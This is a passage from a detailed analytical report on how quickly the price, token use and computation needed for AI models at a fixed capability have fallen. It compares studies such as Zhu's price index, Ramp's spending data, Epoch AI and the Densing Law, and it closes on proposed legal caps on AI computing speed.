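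With the main method, dropping the anchors lowers the rate by only 0.17, and the interval for that difference includes zero, so it is unclear how much the suspect benchmarks inflate the 0.51 figure. In any case, a stable ranking does not show that a capability scale is good enough for a price index.

### What changed between the two versions

In the August version, Zhu reported that prices fell 2.1x a year from January 2025 to August 2026, a log rate of 0.73. The difference from the later figure comes from the August prices, which Zhu had taken from live web pages, whereas all the earlier ones came from archived copies. Only 9 listings appeared in both July and August. The index dropped by about a third between those months, although the median price change among the 203 models that Zhu could identify in both was zero. Zhu concluded that the change of source caused the drop and ended the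 revised index in July.

Zhu also withdrew the claim that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The August version attributed this to reasoning models, whose token use grew faster than token prices fell. The revised version gives three estimates of the yearly change in that price, in logs.

| Method | Period | Yearly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
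| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Two of the estimates show a rise and one shows a fall. Every interval includes zero, so the data cannot show whether the average price of a completed task went up or down.

The main problem is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to all the earlier months. The series therefore can't show whether a model came to use fewer tokens during its life.

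For the same reason, these estimates can't test the rate of 13x a year that Emberson and Roodman found. Zhu's data on cost per task also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier.

### What American companies paid

List prices leave out discounts and don't show which models customers buy. Ramp's spending data cover both. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, a pace of about 2.9x a year. But March was the peak, so starting there makes the trend look steeper.

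These averages don't hold capability fixed. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, quotes Ramp's chief economist, who attributes the fall to both price cuts and customers moving to simpler models. Some companies have set cheaper models as the default for their staff.

The average price a company pays per token depends heavily on which models it uses. According to Ramp, businesses in April 2026 paid $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, $0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.42 for GPT-5.5. A company that split its tokens evenly between Opus and Sonnet would pay $0.81 on average. Moving to 20% Opus and 80% Sonnet would cut that average by 14%, to $0.70, with no change in either model's price. A company can also lower its average by reusing stored input.

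The most expensive model on Ramp's April list was also the oldest, GPT-4o at $2.31. Some customers were clearly nowhere near the cheapest-model frontier.

The average for April was $0.72, so either most of the fall since March happened within a few weeks or Ramp calculated the two averages differently. Roytburg also reports that average prices paid to the two largest sellers fell between the start of August and early September, by 38% to $0.48 for OpenAI and by 22% to $0.90 for Anthropic. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% just before these declines.

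### Why 1.7x and 13x can both be right

| Estimate | Period | Log rate | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.1x |
| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7x |
| OECD index, updated | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 0.7 | 2x |
| OECD index, first version | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4x |
| Epoch AI, cheapest model | 2023 to 2026 | 2.56 | 13x |

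In log terms, Epoch AI's rate is five times Zhu's. Much of that gap must come from what each study measures. For a company that tests new models as they come out and switches whenever it can save money, the relevant rate is closer to 13x. A statistician who wants to know how much AI the country bought needs an index of the whole market, ideally one that gives more weight to models with more customers.

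The different dates explain only a little of the gap. The OECD's first index covers almost the same months as Epoch AI's March 2025 study, but the index fell 2.4x a year, while the slowest of Epoch AI's trend lines fell 9x a year.

The choice of models matters much more. Zhu gives an obscure or outdated listing the same weight as a popular one, while the cheapest-model frontier includes only models that are the best deal for some score. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between their frontier and all models.

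Zhu also ran a check on 56 models with known usage in 2025. Even with equal weights, their quality-adjusted price fell at a log rate of 1.94, or 7x a year. Weighting each model by its share of tokens raised the rate to 3.07, or 22x. The check covered few models over a single year and used a different estimator from the main index, so 22x isn't a reliable figure for the market. But it suggests that prices fell much faster for the models people use than for the average listing. If that holds more widely, a usage-weighted index could be much closer to Epoch AI's rate than to Zhu's. Zhu also traced the cheapest model at two capability cut-offs, which is another way to remove the old listings.

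Another part of the gap comes from how many tokens models use per question. Shorter answers, like GPT-5.6 Luna's on GPQA Diamond, lower Epoch AI's cost per question but not the price per token in Zhu's main index.

The studies' findings for 2026 are harder to reconcile. Zhu's index was flat from January to July, while Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on FrontierMath dropped sharply in the middle of the year. Both can be true, because one cheap new model can greatly lower the minimum cost of reaching a given score while barely moving an average over hundreds of listings. But Zhu's uncertainty interval for those months is wide, and the FrontierMath drop is a single case. Zhu recommends measuring each model's token use every month, which would help settle whether typical customers are paying less for finished work.

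## How the rate depends on the capability level chosen

In studies that follow the cheapest model at a fixed score, the rate depends on the score chosen. Cost usually falls faster for scores that only recent models can reach. Epoch AI's 2025 range of 9x to 900x was an early sign of this, and later studies with more models found the same pattern over a narrower range.

### Faster falls at higher scores

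Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score and traced the lowest cost of running the benchmark within each band. That cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x a year in the lowest. The rate for all scores together was 5.3x a year, far from the rate in either of those bands.

For scores between 40% and 60%, the cost dropped so suddenly that a straight line fits badly. Open-weight models in that range show no such drop, so Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused the drop. At other scores, open-weight models follow the general pattern, with costs falling faster at the top scores.

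The lowest band's rate probably understates what a customer could save. A model counts only in the band that contains its score. If a new model is cheaper than everything in the lowest band but scores 45%, the band's cost stays the same, even though a customer who needs only 35% would save money by switching. As small models improve, more of the cheapest ones score too high to count in the lowest band.

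Zhu avoided this problem by including every model above a capability cut-off. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the lowest price per token among models above the January 2025 median fell by a factor of 1.6 a year (a log rate of 0.46). Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of 2.3 a year (a log rate of 0.84).

The rate at the 75th percentile is very uncertain. Zhu's 20 sets of plausible capability values all give the same rate at the median, but at the 75th percentile they give log rates from 0.22 to 1.45 (1.2x to 4.3x). That range includes the median's rate, so these two cut-offs alone can't show that cost fell faster at higher capability. Only 14 models were above the median in January 2025, and only 7 were above the 75th percentile, so a change in one model's estimated capability can change the starting price.

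By July 2026, 268 models met the lower cut-off and 258 of them also met the higher one, so the lowest price was probably similar for both. If it was identical, the two rates differ only because the cheapest model meeting the higher cut-off in January 2025 cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest meeting the lower one.

Zhu's main regression shows the same pattern with far more models. Over time, extra capability added less to a model's price. Over about a year and a half, the price of a model one standard deviation more capable than another fell 1.8 times as far using the best single estimates of capability, and 1.4 times as far using the 20 plausible values.

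Both of Zhu's cut-off rates are far below 31x, partly because Zhu's series measures the price per token and so leaves out any savings from shorter answers.

### Faster falls at newer scores

Emberson and Roodman looked at how the rate of decline changes with the time since a model first reached a given score. According to Pplware, the cost of achieving a score, averaged over their five benchmarks, falls 66% a quarter when the score is new and 32% a quarter two years later. A fall of 66% a quarter is about 75x a year (1 / 0.34^4).

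| Age of the capability | Fall per quarter | Log rate | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | 4.32 | 75x | 1.9 months |
| Two years | 32% | 1.54 | 4.7x | 5.4 months |
| Average of all ages in the data | 47% | 2.54 | 13x | 3.3 months |

The 75x figure is sensitive to rounding, since a fall of 65% a quarter would give 67x and 67% would give 84x. The pace also doesn't last a full year. Suppose the natural log of the annual rate falls linearly from 4.32 to 1.54 over the two years. A task that costs $100 when a model first manages it would then cost about $14 after six months, $2.67 after a year and 29 cents after two. The cost would fall 37x in the first year and 9x in the second, an average of 19x a year.

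On the same line, the pace slows to 13x at about 15 months, so the average depends on how old the scores in a study are. Adding a few more years of data for the same scores would lower the average, even if every new capability still got cheaper as quickly as before. The straight line can't continue for long, because it would reach zero after about three years.

The Hindustan Times column describes the age pattern as pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks. Even on a hard test, the price of reaching an expensive score can fall quite slowly at first. Epoch AI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath gives a price fall of only about 5x a year, though it uses two chosen models, and a third may have been cheaper than either.

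### Is it the score or its age?

Models have usually reached high scores more recently than low ones, so a study that compares only high and low scores can mistake an effect of how long ago a score was first reached for an effect of its difficulty. The GPQA Diamond bands have this problem because Gundlach and colleagues' prices begin in April 2024, after the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% had fallen 75-fold. The lowest band therefore covers an old capability only after the steepest fall in its price.

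The highest band covers a capability that models reached only recently. In Epoch AI's data, the record in June 2024 was 56%, so nobody could have tracked a score above 60% for more than 17 months by November 2025, when Gundlach and colleagues' prices end. On the straight line above, a capability tracked for its first 12 to 18 months falls in price by 26x to 37x a year, so the 31x in the highest band is about what its age alone would predict.

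Age explains the lowest band less well. It would predict a rate closer to 5x at two years, but Gundlach and colleagues found 1.7x. Some of the gap may come from leaving out better models, and some from a minimum price for small models.

In an earlier paper from the same research group, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues sorted models into bands by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Prices fell much more in the highest band than in the lower ones. The researchers suggested that the lower bands might show an equally steep fall if the data included prices for earlier models.

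Epoch AI's 2025 table allows a rough test of this because some of its price trends start when a score was new and cover similar lengths of time. On MMLU, the price of matching GPT-3.5's score of 65% fell 16x a year over 22 months, and the price of matching GPT-4's 86% fell at the same rate over 23 months. The price of scoring 87% fell 36x a year, but that trend starts eight months later than the one for 86%.

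GPQA Diamond gives a similar result. The lowest posted price for a score of 33% fell 75-fold in the year after GPT-4 reached it, and the price for 50% fell at about 86x a year in the 13 months after GPT-4 Turbo reached it. These comparisons involve few models, and both GPQA Diamond periods include the start of the price drop in spring 2024, so the calendar date may matter as well as the time since a score was first reached. Still, they suggest that the rate depends more on how recently a score was first reached than on how high it is.

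### One score, six rates

The measured rate also depends heavily on the start and end dates, as prices for matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond show. Each row below uses posted prices from Epoch AI's 2025 data for the cheapest model at that score.

| Start | End | Price | Months | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | November 2023 | $37.50 to $15.00 | 8 | 4x |
| March 2023 | March 2024 | $37.50 to $0.50 | 12 | 75x |
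| November 2023 | May 2024 | $15.00 to $0.13 | 6 | 13,000x |
| March 2024 | December 2024 | $0.50 to $0.12 | 9 | 7x |
| May 2024 | December 2024 | $0.13 to $0.12 | 7 | 1.1x |
| March 2023 | December 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 21 | 27x |

All six rates are correct, and only the dates differ. The 13,000x rate is unsuitable as a forecast because it depends on the assumption that a 115-fold fall over six months would be followed by another in the next six. The 1.1x rate is equally unhelpful as a description of the whole period.

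This score doesn't follow the average age pattern very closely either. Its price fell slowly for eight months, dropped sharply, and then stayed flat. Emberson and Roodman's smoother pattern comes from averaging many scores, so a customer waiting for one particular task to get cheaper should expect a much less steady decline.

Zhu's index also falls in steps, even though it covers the whole market. GPT-5 nano, a very small OpenAI model, accounts for 43% of the index's largest monthly drop, in September 2025. A study that began a month later would have missed that drop.

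### Why new capabilities get cheaper so quickly

Emberson and Roodman offer one possible explanation, which they did not test. The first company to reach a new level can charge a premium because nobody else sells anything as good, and the premium disappears once competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of running the models falls more slowly than the price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out that such a fall must end, because competition can't keep lowering prices once they are close to cost.

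Open-weight models should show less of this effect. In the MMLU-Pro data, their prices fell 7x to 28x a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8x, and the rate varied much less between bands than it did across all models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues took this as evidence that competition caused the steepest falls. But they used mid-2025 prices for every model, whatever its release date, so the data would not include any premium that hosts charged when a new open-weight model launched. The group's later paper used archived prices and found faster falls at higher scores among open-weight models.

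A premium would also have to be very large to explain the whole age effect. The straight line gives a 350-fold fall in price over two years. If the cost of running the models fell at a steady 4.7x a year, that would account for a factor of 22, and shrinking margins would have to account for the remaining factor of 16. A seller that ended up charging only its costs would have had to start by charging 16 times its costs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that margins have a smaller effect. Their frontier rate for all models is 1.2 times the open-weight rate on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times on the mock AIME. These are averages over scores of all ages, so the effect on new scores could be larger.

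Some of the early cost is inefficiency. Developers trying to set a record have little reason to save money. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Later models can reach the same score with less computation. In the FrontierMath example, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens. A shrinking premium can't explain it, because the cheaper run used the model with the higher price per token.

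Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. They need the large model first, so the savings come after a capability appears, and much of the gain may arrive within the first year or two. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one reason for the faster fall at high scores, but they have no data on which models were distilled. In the MMLU-Pro data, the fewest active parameters needed for a given score also followed very different trends for strong and weak models. Profit margins don't affect parameter counts, so at least some of the difference between bands must be technical.

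Their other technical suggestion is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model consists of many parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. This would make the rate depend on the score itself, apart from how long ago models first reached it. Among open-weight models in November 2025, mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest choice for high scores on GPQA Diamond. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were still the cheapest for the lowest scores, but their scores levelled off at about 60%. Gundlach and colleagues think each expert may need a minimum size to be useful, which would rule out the design for very small models. But the mixture-of-experts models were mostly newer and may have had other advantages.

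At the bottom of the range, prices may have little room left to fall, because a seller has to pay for chips and electricity however small the model is. All 21 lines in Epoch AI's 2025 table ended at 7 to 18 cents per million tokens, from starting prices between $2 and $60, so the rate for each line depended almost entirely on its starting price and how long ago it started. In Ramp's data for April 2026, GPT-5-nano still cost 7 cents. Gundlach and colleagues note that the rate in their lowest band, 1.7x a year, is close to the measured improvement in the energy efficiency of AI models. One would expect this if most other savings at low scores had already been made.

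The floor applies less strictly to the cost per task, because a model can also use fewer tokens.

Two features of the measurements exaggerate the contrast between new and old capabilities. A new score has only a short price history, so one cheap release can produce a very high annual rate. On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run reached about the same score as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. That pace would be 10,000x a year, while Gundlach and colleagues' regression on the same benchmark gives 11.7x. Epoch AI's 2025 rule of at least four data points per line further exaggerates the rates for new scores, because a seven-month-old score can have four successive price lows only if its price has been falling quickly, so the slow cases drop out of the sample.

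The measured rate also depends on how the thresholds are set. Epoch AI set each one at the score of a record-breaking model, so every line starts when that score is newest and usually most expensive. If the record-breaker had a lucky test run, later models have to match an inflated score, which slows the measured fall. A lucky run by a later, cheap model, as Phi 4 may have had, makes the fall look faster. Ihle's thresholds are spaced at fixed steps of five percentage points, so they don't depend on any one model's result, but each line still starts with the first model to cross the threshold.

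Price premiums, inefficient first models and distillation would all make prices fall faster early on, but the available data can't separate their effects. The evidence is better for the capability levels where prices fell slowly, because those prices started low and had little room to fall.

### How to read a quoted rate

A rate is hard to interpret without five pieces of information.

- **The score.** A rate for GPT-4's level says little about the price of what the newest models can do, and the reverse is also true.
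- **The benchmark.** The same model can match GPT-4 on one test and fall well short on another.
- **The start date.** It matters whether the score was new at that point, and whether a large price cut had just happened or was about to.
- **The window.** For anything shorter than a year, the total fall is more informative than the annual rate.
- **The number of models.** If only a handful set the trend, the rate should still hold roughly when the last one is left out.

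*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) illustrates Emberson and Roodman's average fall of 13x a year with a 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond. The average covers many scores on five benchmarks, while the example covers a single score on one benchmark. The example's rate of about 81x a year is about six times the average and close to the 75x that Emberson and Roodman found for new capabilities.

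## From price to computation: how fast the operations needed fell

Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and fuller use of each chip all lower the price of an answer without reducing the number of operations it takes. The FLOP needed for a fixed score have therefore fallen more slowly than the price, probably falling about 3x a year. The evidence for this rate is much weaker than the evidence on prices, because most companies publish their prices but not the sizes of their models.

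### Price cuts that save no operations

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists six causes of the thousandfold fall in price that Appenzeller found between 2021 and 2024: better chips, lower-precision numbers inside the models, better software, smaller models, better training and tougher competition. Only smaller models and better training clearly reduce FLOP. A smaller model performs fewer operations per token, and better training lets it match a larger one.

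Shorter numbers save memory and energy, but a model with 4-bit parameters performs as many operations as the same model with 16-bit ones. (Whether a legal cap treats the two alike depends on how the law defines an operation.)

Better software mostly keeps the chips busier. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, a host uses one fetch to generate a token for each of many customers, without changing the FLOP per query. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found that handling 64 queries at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as handling them one by one.

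Some software even increases the number of operations. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so any work on rejected tokens is wasted.

The fall in FLOP seems to explain only part of the fall in token prices. A model needs about as many FLOP to read a token as to write one, so a smaller model should lower input and output prices by the same factor. But Gundlach and colleagues found in their 2025 data on MMLU-Pro that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices.

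### The formula and what it leaves out

The usual approximation is:

FLOP per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The tokens include the input, the answer and any hidden reasoning.

Two open-weight models show how much the token count matters. *CyberCertBench* (2026), a test of cybersecurity knowledge, reports that Qwen3 14B was "highly competitive" with Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 29 times its size. The token counts below are invented.

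| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3 14B, short answer | Qwen3 14B, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| Input tokens | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Output tokens | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| FLOP per question | 2.4 × 10^14 | 8.4 × 10^12 | 6.2 × 10^13 |
| Saving compared with Llama | | 29x | 3.9x |

If the smaller model answers as briefly as the larger one, the FLOP needed fall in proportion to model size, but most of that reduction disappears if the smaller model reasons for 2,000 tokens first.

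Measurements on small models fit the formula. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), Qwen3 4B produced about three times as many tokens per mathematics question as the similarly sized Gemma 3 4B and used about three times as much energy. Training a model to reason more briefly also saves FLOP without making it smaller. *Think Right* (2025) reports that such training cut the FLOP a 4-billion-parameter model used on a contest problem by 27%, from 4.6 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^13. By the formula, those figures correspond to about 5,800 and 4,100 tokens.

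The formula omits attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width FLOP for every earlier token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each earlier token adds about half a million FLOP. The formula gives 16 billion FLOP per token for this model, and attention adds the same amount again after about 30,000 tokens. Omitting it hardly affects the estimate for a short exam question but can make the estimate much too low for an agent that works through long documents.

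The formula also covers only one attempt. If a system answers each question eight times and picks the most common answer, it needs about eight times as many FLOP.

### The 3x estimate from open-weight prices

Companies rarely disclose FLOP counts, so Gundlach and colleagues worked backwards from prices. They assumed that competition keeps the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it, then removed the part of the price drop due to cheaper hardware. They estimate that the rest, about 3x a year, came from better algorithms. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

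| Open-weight models | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, before the hardware adjustment | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Frontier models, after it | 3.2x (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3x (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All models, after it | 0.85x (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9x (1.0 to 3.6) |

The 3x figure is less certain than the close match between the two frontier estimates suggests. Each estimate uses 30 to 35 price points over 20 months and has an interval from about 1.5x to 7x or 8x. Among all open-weight models, the estimate for GPQA Diamond is a slight rise in cost, so the result depends heavily on which models are included.

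The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues multiply by 0.7, as if the price of a given amount of computing power fell 30% a year. But their source is an Epoch AI estimate, and its title gives around 30% as the yearly improvement in performance per dollar. If so, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, and the adjustment should be to divide by 1.3, which raises the two estimates to 3.5x and 3.6x.

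A bigger problem is that the remainder still includes gains from better serving. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier paper that they count 4-bit numbers and better scheduling as algorithmic progress, neither of which strictly saves FLOP. Appenzeller credited 4-bit numbers with a fourfold gain. If hosts made that gain evenly over three years, it came to about 1.6x a year, and removing it would lower the 3.2x estimate to 2x. Nobody knows how much of the gain fell within the 20 months that the estimate covers.

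The earlier paper partly avoids this problem because it used mid-2025 prices for both old and new models. All the hosts were therefore using 2025 hardware and software, and most serving improvements should have lowered the prices of old models too. The paper's regressions on open-weight models showed prices falling about 3x to 4x a year. But it found a rate of about 12x when it followed only the cheapest models in each score band, and it measured the price per token without counting how many tokens each model used.

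The estimate also assumes that hosts had thin profit margins. If hosts earned comfortable profits in 2024 and competition had eliminated them by late 2025, the number of FLOP needed fell less than estimated. Hosts can also charge less by making customers wait longer. Gundlach and colleagues chose the cheapest host for each model partly to keep this effect small.

The 3x figure could also be too low if the companies behind proprietary models found savings that open-weight developers missed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall on the full frontier to competition, but some of it may come from better small models.

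Other methods have not settled the rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used it as an input to a model of how AI could speed up AI research. He found that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and that uncertainty about the rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

### The Densing Law

Model sizes provide more direct evidence than prices. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, studied how many parameters open-weight models need for a given level of performance. They define a model's capability density as:

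density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 12 divided by 4, or 3.

To estimate effective parameters, the researchers trained six small reference models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted two curves. One predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer, from its size and the amount of training data. The other predicts the benchmark score from the loss. With both curves, they could work back from any score to the size of the reference model that would reach it, assuming training on one trillion tokens. They did this for five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then fitted an exponential trend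 to the highest density reached at each date.

In the 2024 preprint, which covers 29 models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. That version covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

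Xiao and colleagues also compared density with prices. The price of performance above GPT-3.5's level halved about every 2.6 months, a 24x fall per year. The preprint's doubling time for density implies that the model size needed for the same performance fell 12x per year. They attribute the gap to better serving systems. If both rates are right, smaller models account for about four-fifths of the price fall in log terms, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about 2x per year.

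But FLOP per task has probably fallen more slowly than 11x a year. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length, and they counted parameters instead of operations. If a newer model is half the size but generates twice as many tokens, its density doubles while its FLOP per task stays the same. For this reason, the researchers suggest that future measures of density use FLOP.

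Smaller models don't always need more tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that larger models' correct solutions to arithmetic and algorithmic problems were not systematically shorter than smaller models' solutions. Token use for a fixed score can also fall, as it did in Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison. Changes in token use could therefore slow the decline in FLOP or speed it up.

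The density estimates also rely on a long extrapolation. A 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 has 27 billion effective parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The densest models also tend to be small. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open-weight models of its time but far from the densest, so the parameters needed for the highest scores may not have fallen as fast as the trend implies. Xiao and colleagues warn that some models had probably seen test questions or similar material in training, which could make the trend too steep.

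### Facts are harder to compress

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that the Densing Law applies to skills such as reasoning but not to factual knowledge. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store that fact. Even if the year is known to fall between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits, and models store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

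Li tested whether the Densing Law holds for factual knowledge, using 1,400 questions that ranged from well-known facts to very obscure ones. If it did, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. For questions about rare facts, a newer model is hardly better than an old one of the same size.

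The FLOP needed for such questions can still fall. In a dense model, all parameters are active, but in a mixture-of-experts model only some are active at a time. Li found that total parameters predict the factual knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, which suggests that inactive parameters still store facts. A developer can therefore keep the facts in a large model and reduce the number of active parameters.

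The FLOP formula should include only active parameters, which can fall even as total parameters rise. Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion. It therefore needs about 2.5 times fewer FLOP per token than Mixtral, even though it has 2.5 times as many parameters in total.

### PaLM and Phi-3-mini

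In 2022, the smallest model with a score above 60% on MMLU in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction in parameters in two years, or about 12x a year. Both models are dense and can answer a multiple-choice question in very few tokens, so the FLOP per question fell by about the same factor.

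The rate depends heavily on starting from PaLM, which was unusually large for its score because Google had trained it on little text for its size. A few days before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind had presented Chinchilla, which scored more than 67% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, the parameter count fell 18-fold in 25 months, or about 4x a year.

### Why training compute is a different quantity

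Researchers have also estimated how quickly models of a given ability come to need less computation to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for newer models that match the capability of older ones with less training computation. These rates can't replace a rate for FLOP per task, because a developer can use more computation in training to make a model that needs less to run.

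Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOP. The largest of Meta's first Llama models, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and scored slightly higher on MMLU.

| | Llama 65B | Llama 3 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 5.5 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | up 1.3x |
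| FLOP per token in use | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^10 | down 8.1x |

In this pair, the computation needed for training did not fall, while the FLOP per token in use fell about 6x a year. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to larger and better training datasets, so much of the saving in use comes from putting more resources into training.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that training efficiency improved about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, and attributes 88% of that gain, in log terms, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The training rate could be similar to the 3x estimate for using models even if their causes differ.

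### What energy measurements add

Energy use depends partly on FLOP, and researchers can measure it directly on open-weight models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, using real chat messages and reasoning questions. They measured accuracy per watt, the share of correct answers divided by the average power the chip drew. Accuracy per watt for the best pairing of model and chip rose 5.3x between 2023 and 2025. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better chips.

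Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1x model contribution as similar to their own estimate of about 3x a year. But the 3.1x covers two years, which makes it 1.8x a year. It also doesn't hold the score fixed. The best model's share of correct answers rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, also a factor of 3.1. The model contribution therefore reflects more correct answers and doesn't measure how much computation the same number of correct answers would need.

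Accuracy per watt also leaves out time, so a chip that takes twice as long at the same power uses twice the energy but gets the same score. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured accuracy per joule, which includes time, the total gain was 18x. Better chips contributed 5.9x and better models contributed 3.1x, the same as for accuracy per watt.

More recent measurements do compare models with similar scores. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined 29 combinations of model, setting and hardware that scored at least 80% on AIME problems. The energy for one correct answer ranged from 1.5 watt-hours for gpt-oss-120b to 50 for GLM-4.7, a 33-fold difference. GLM-4.7 is the newer of the two, so a later release date doesn't guarantee lower energy use. The comparison covers different models on different chips and doesn't track change over time, so it can't be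 used to calculate an annual rate.

Even a reliable trend in energy use would be hard to convert into FLOP when models reason at length. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that a 1.7-billion-parameter model uses 3.55 times as much energy per token when it writes 9,510 tokens as when it writes 2,048. With standard attention, FLOP per token would rise by only about a quarter. Much of the extra energy probably goes to moving stored data about the earlier text.

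### A range for FLOP per task

None of these studies measured FLOP per task at a fixed score over time, so any range has to combine indirect estimates. A defensible range is a 2x to 6x fall per year, with about 3x as the best single estimate.

The lower end of the range is the open-weight estimate after removing a plausible gain from 4-bit numbers. The upper end is close to the rate for the two Llama models, and the rate from comparing Chinchilla with Phi-3-mini falls in between. The Densing Law's 11x is outside the range because it follows the densest models and ignores token use. It would be a reasonable figure for FLOP per token among small models that give short answers.

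Starting from prices gives a similar result. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 13x a year. Dividing by 1.3 for cheaper hardware leaves 10x. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, costs fell 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast on the full frontier as on the open-weight one. If competition explains that gap, removing its effect leaves 4x to 8x. Dividing by a further 1.6 for the use of 4-bit numbers leaves about 2.5x to 5x. These corrections come from different periods and may overlap, so this is only a rough check.

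It is fairly certain that the FLOP needed by the most efficient models fell, and that they fell more slowly than prices. The rate is much less certain and varies by task. It may be above 6x for a score that models have only just reached, since costs fall fastest then, and below 2x for questions about obscure facts. Researchers could narrow the range by studying open-weight models, because developers usually publish these models' active parameter counts and anyone can count the tokens the models use on a benchmark.

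## How quickly a fixed FLOP/s cap loosens

If the computation needed for a fixed task keeps falling about 3x a year, a fixed legal cap on FLOP/s will allow about three times as much work each year as the year before. How much that matters depends on how high the cap starts, what it covers and whether anyone can lower it.

### Proposals to limit the speed of AI

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes two limits to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The computation used to produce any AI output, including training the model, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Exceeding either limit would be illegal unless governments agreed internationally to lift it. Operators would also have to report any system above 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates that reporting threshold with about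 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, so the 10^20 FLOP/s cap corresponds to about 100,000.

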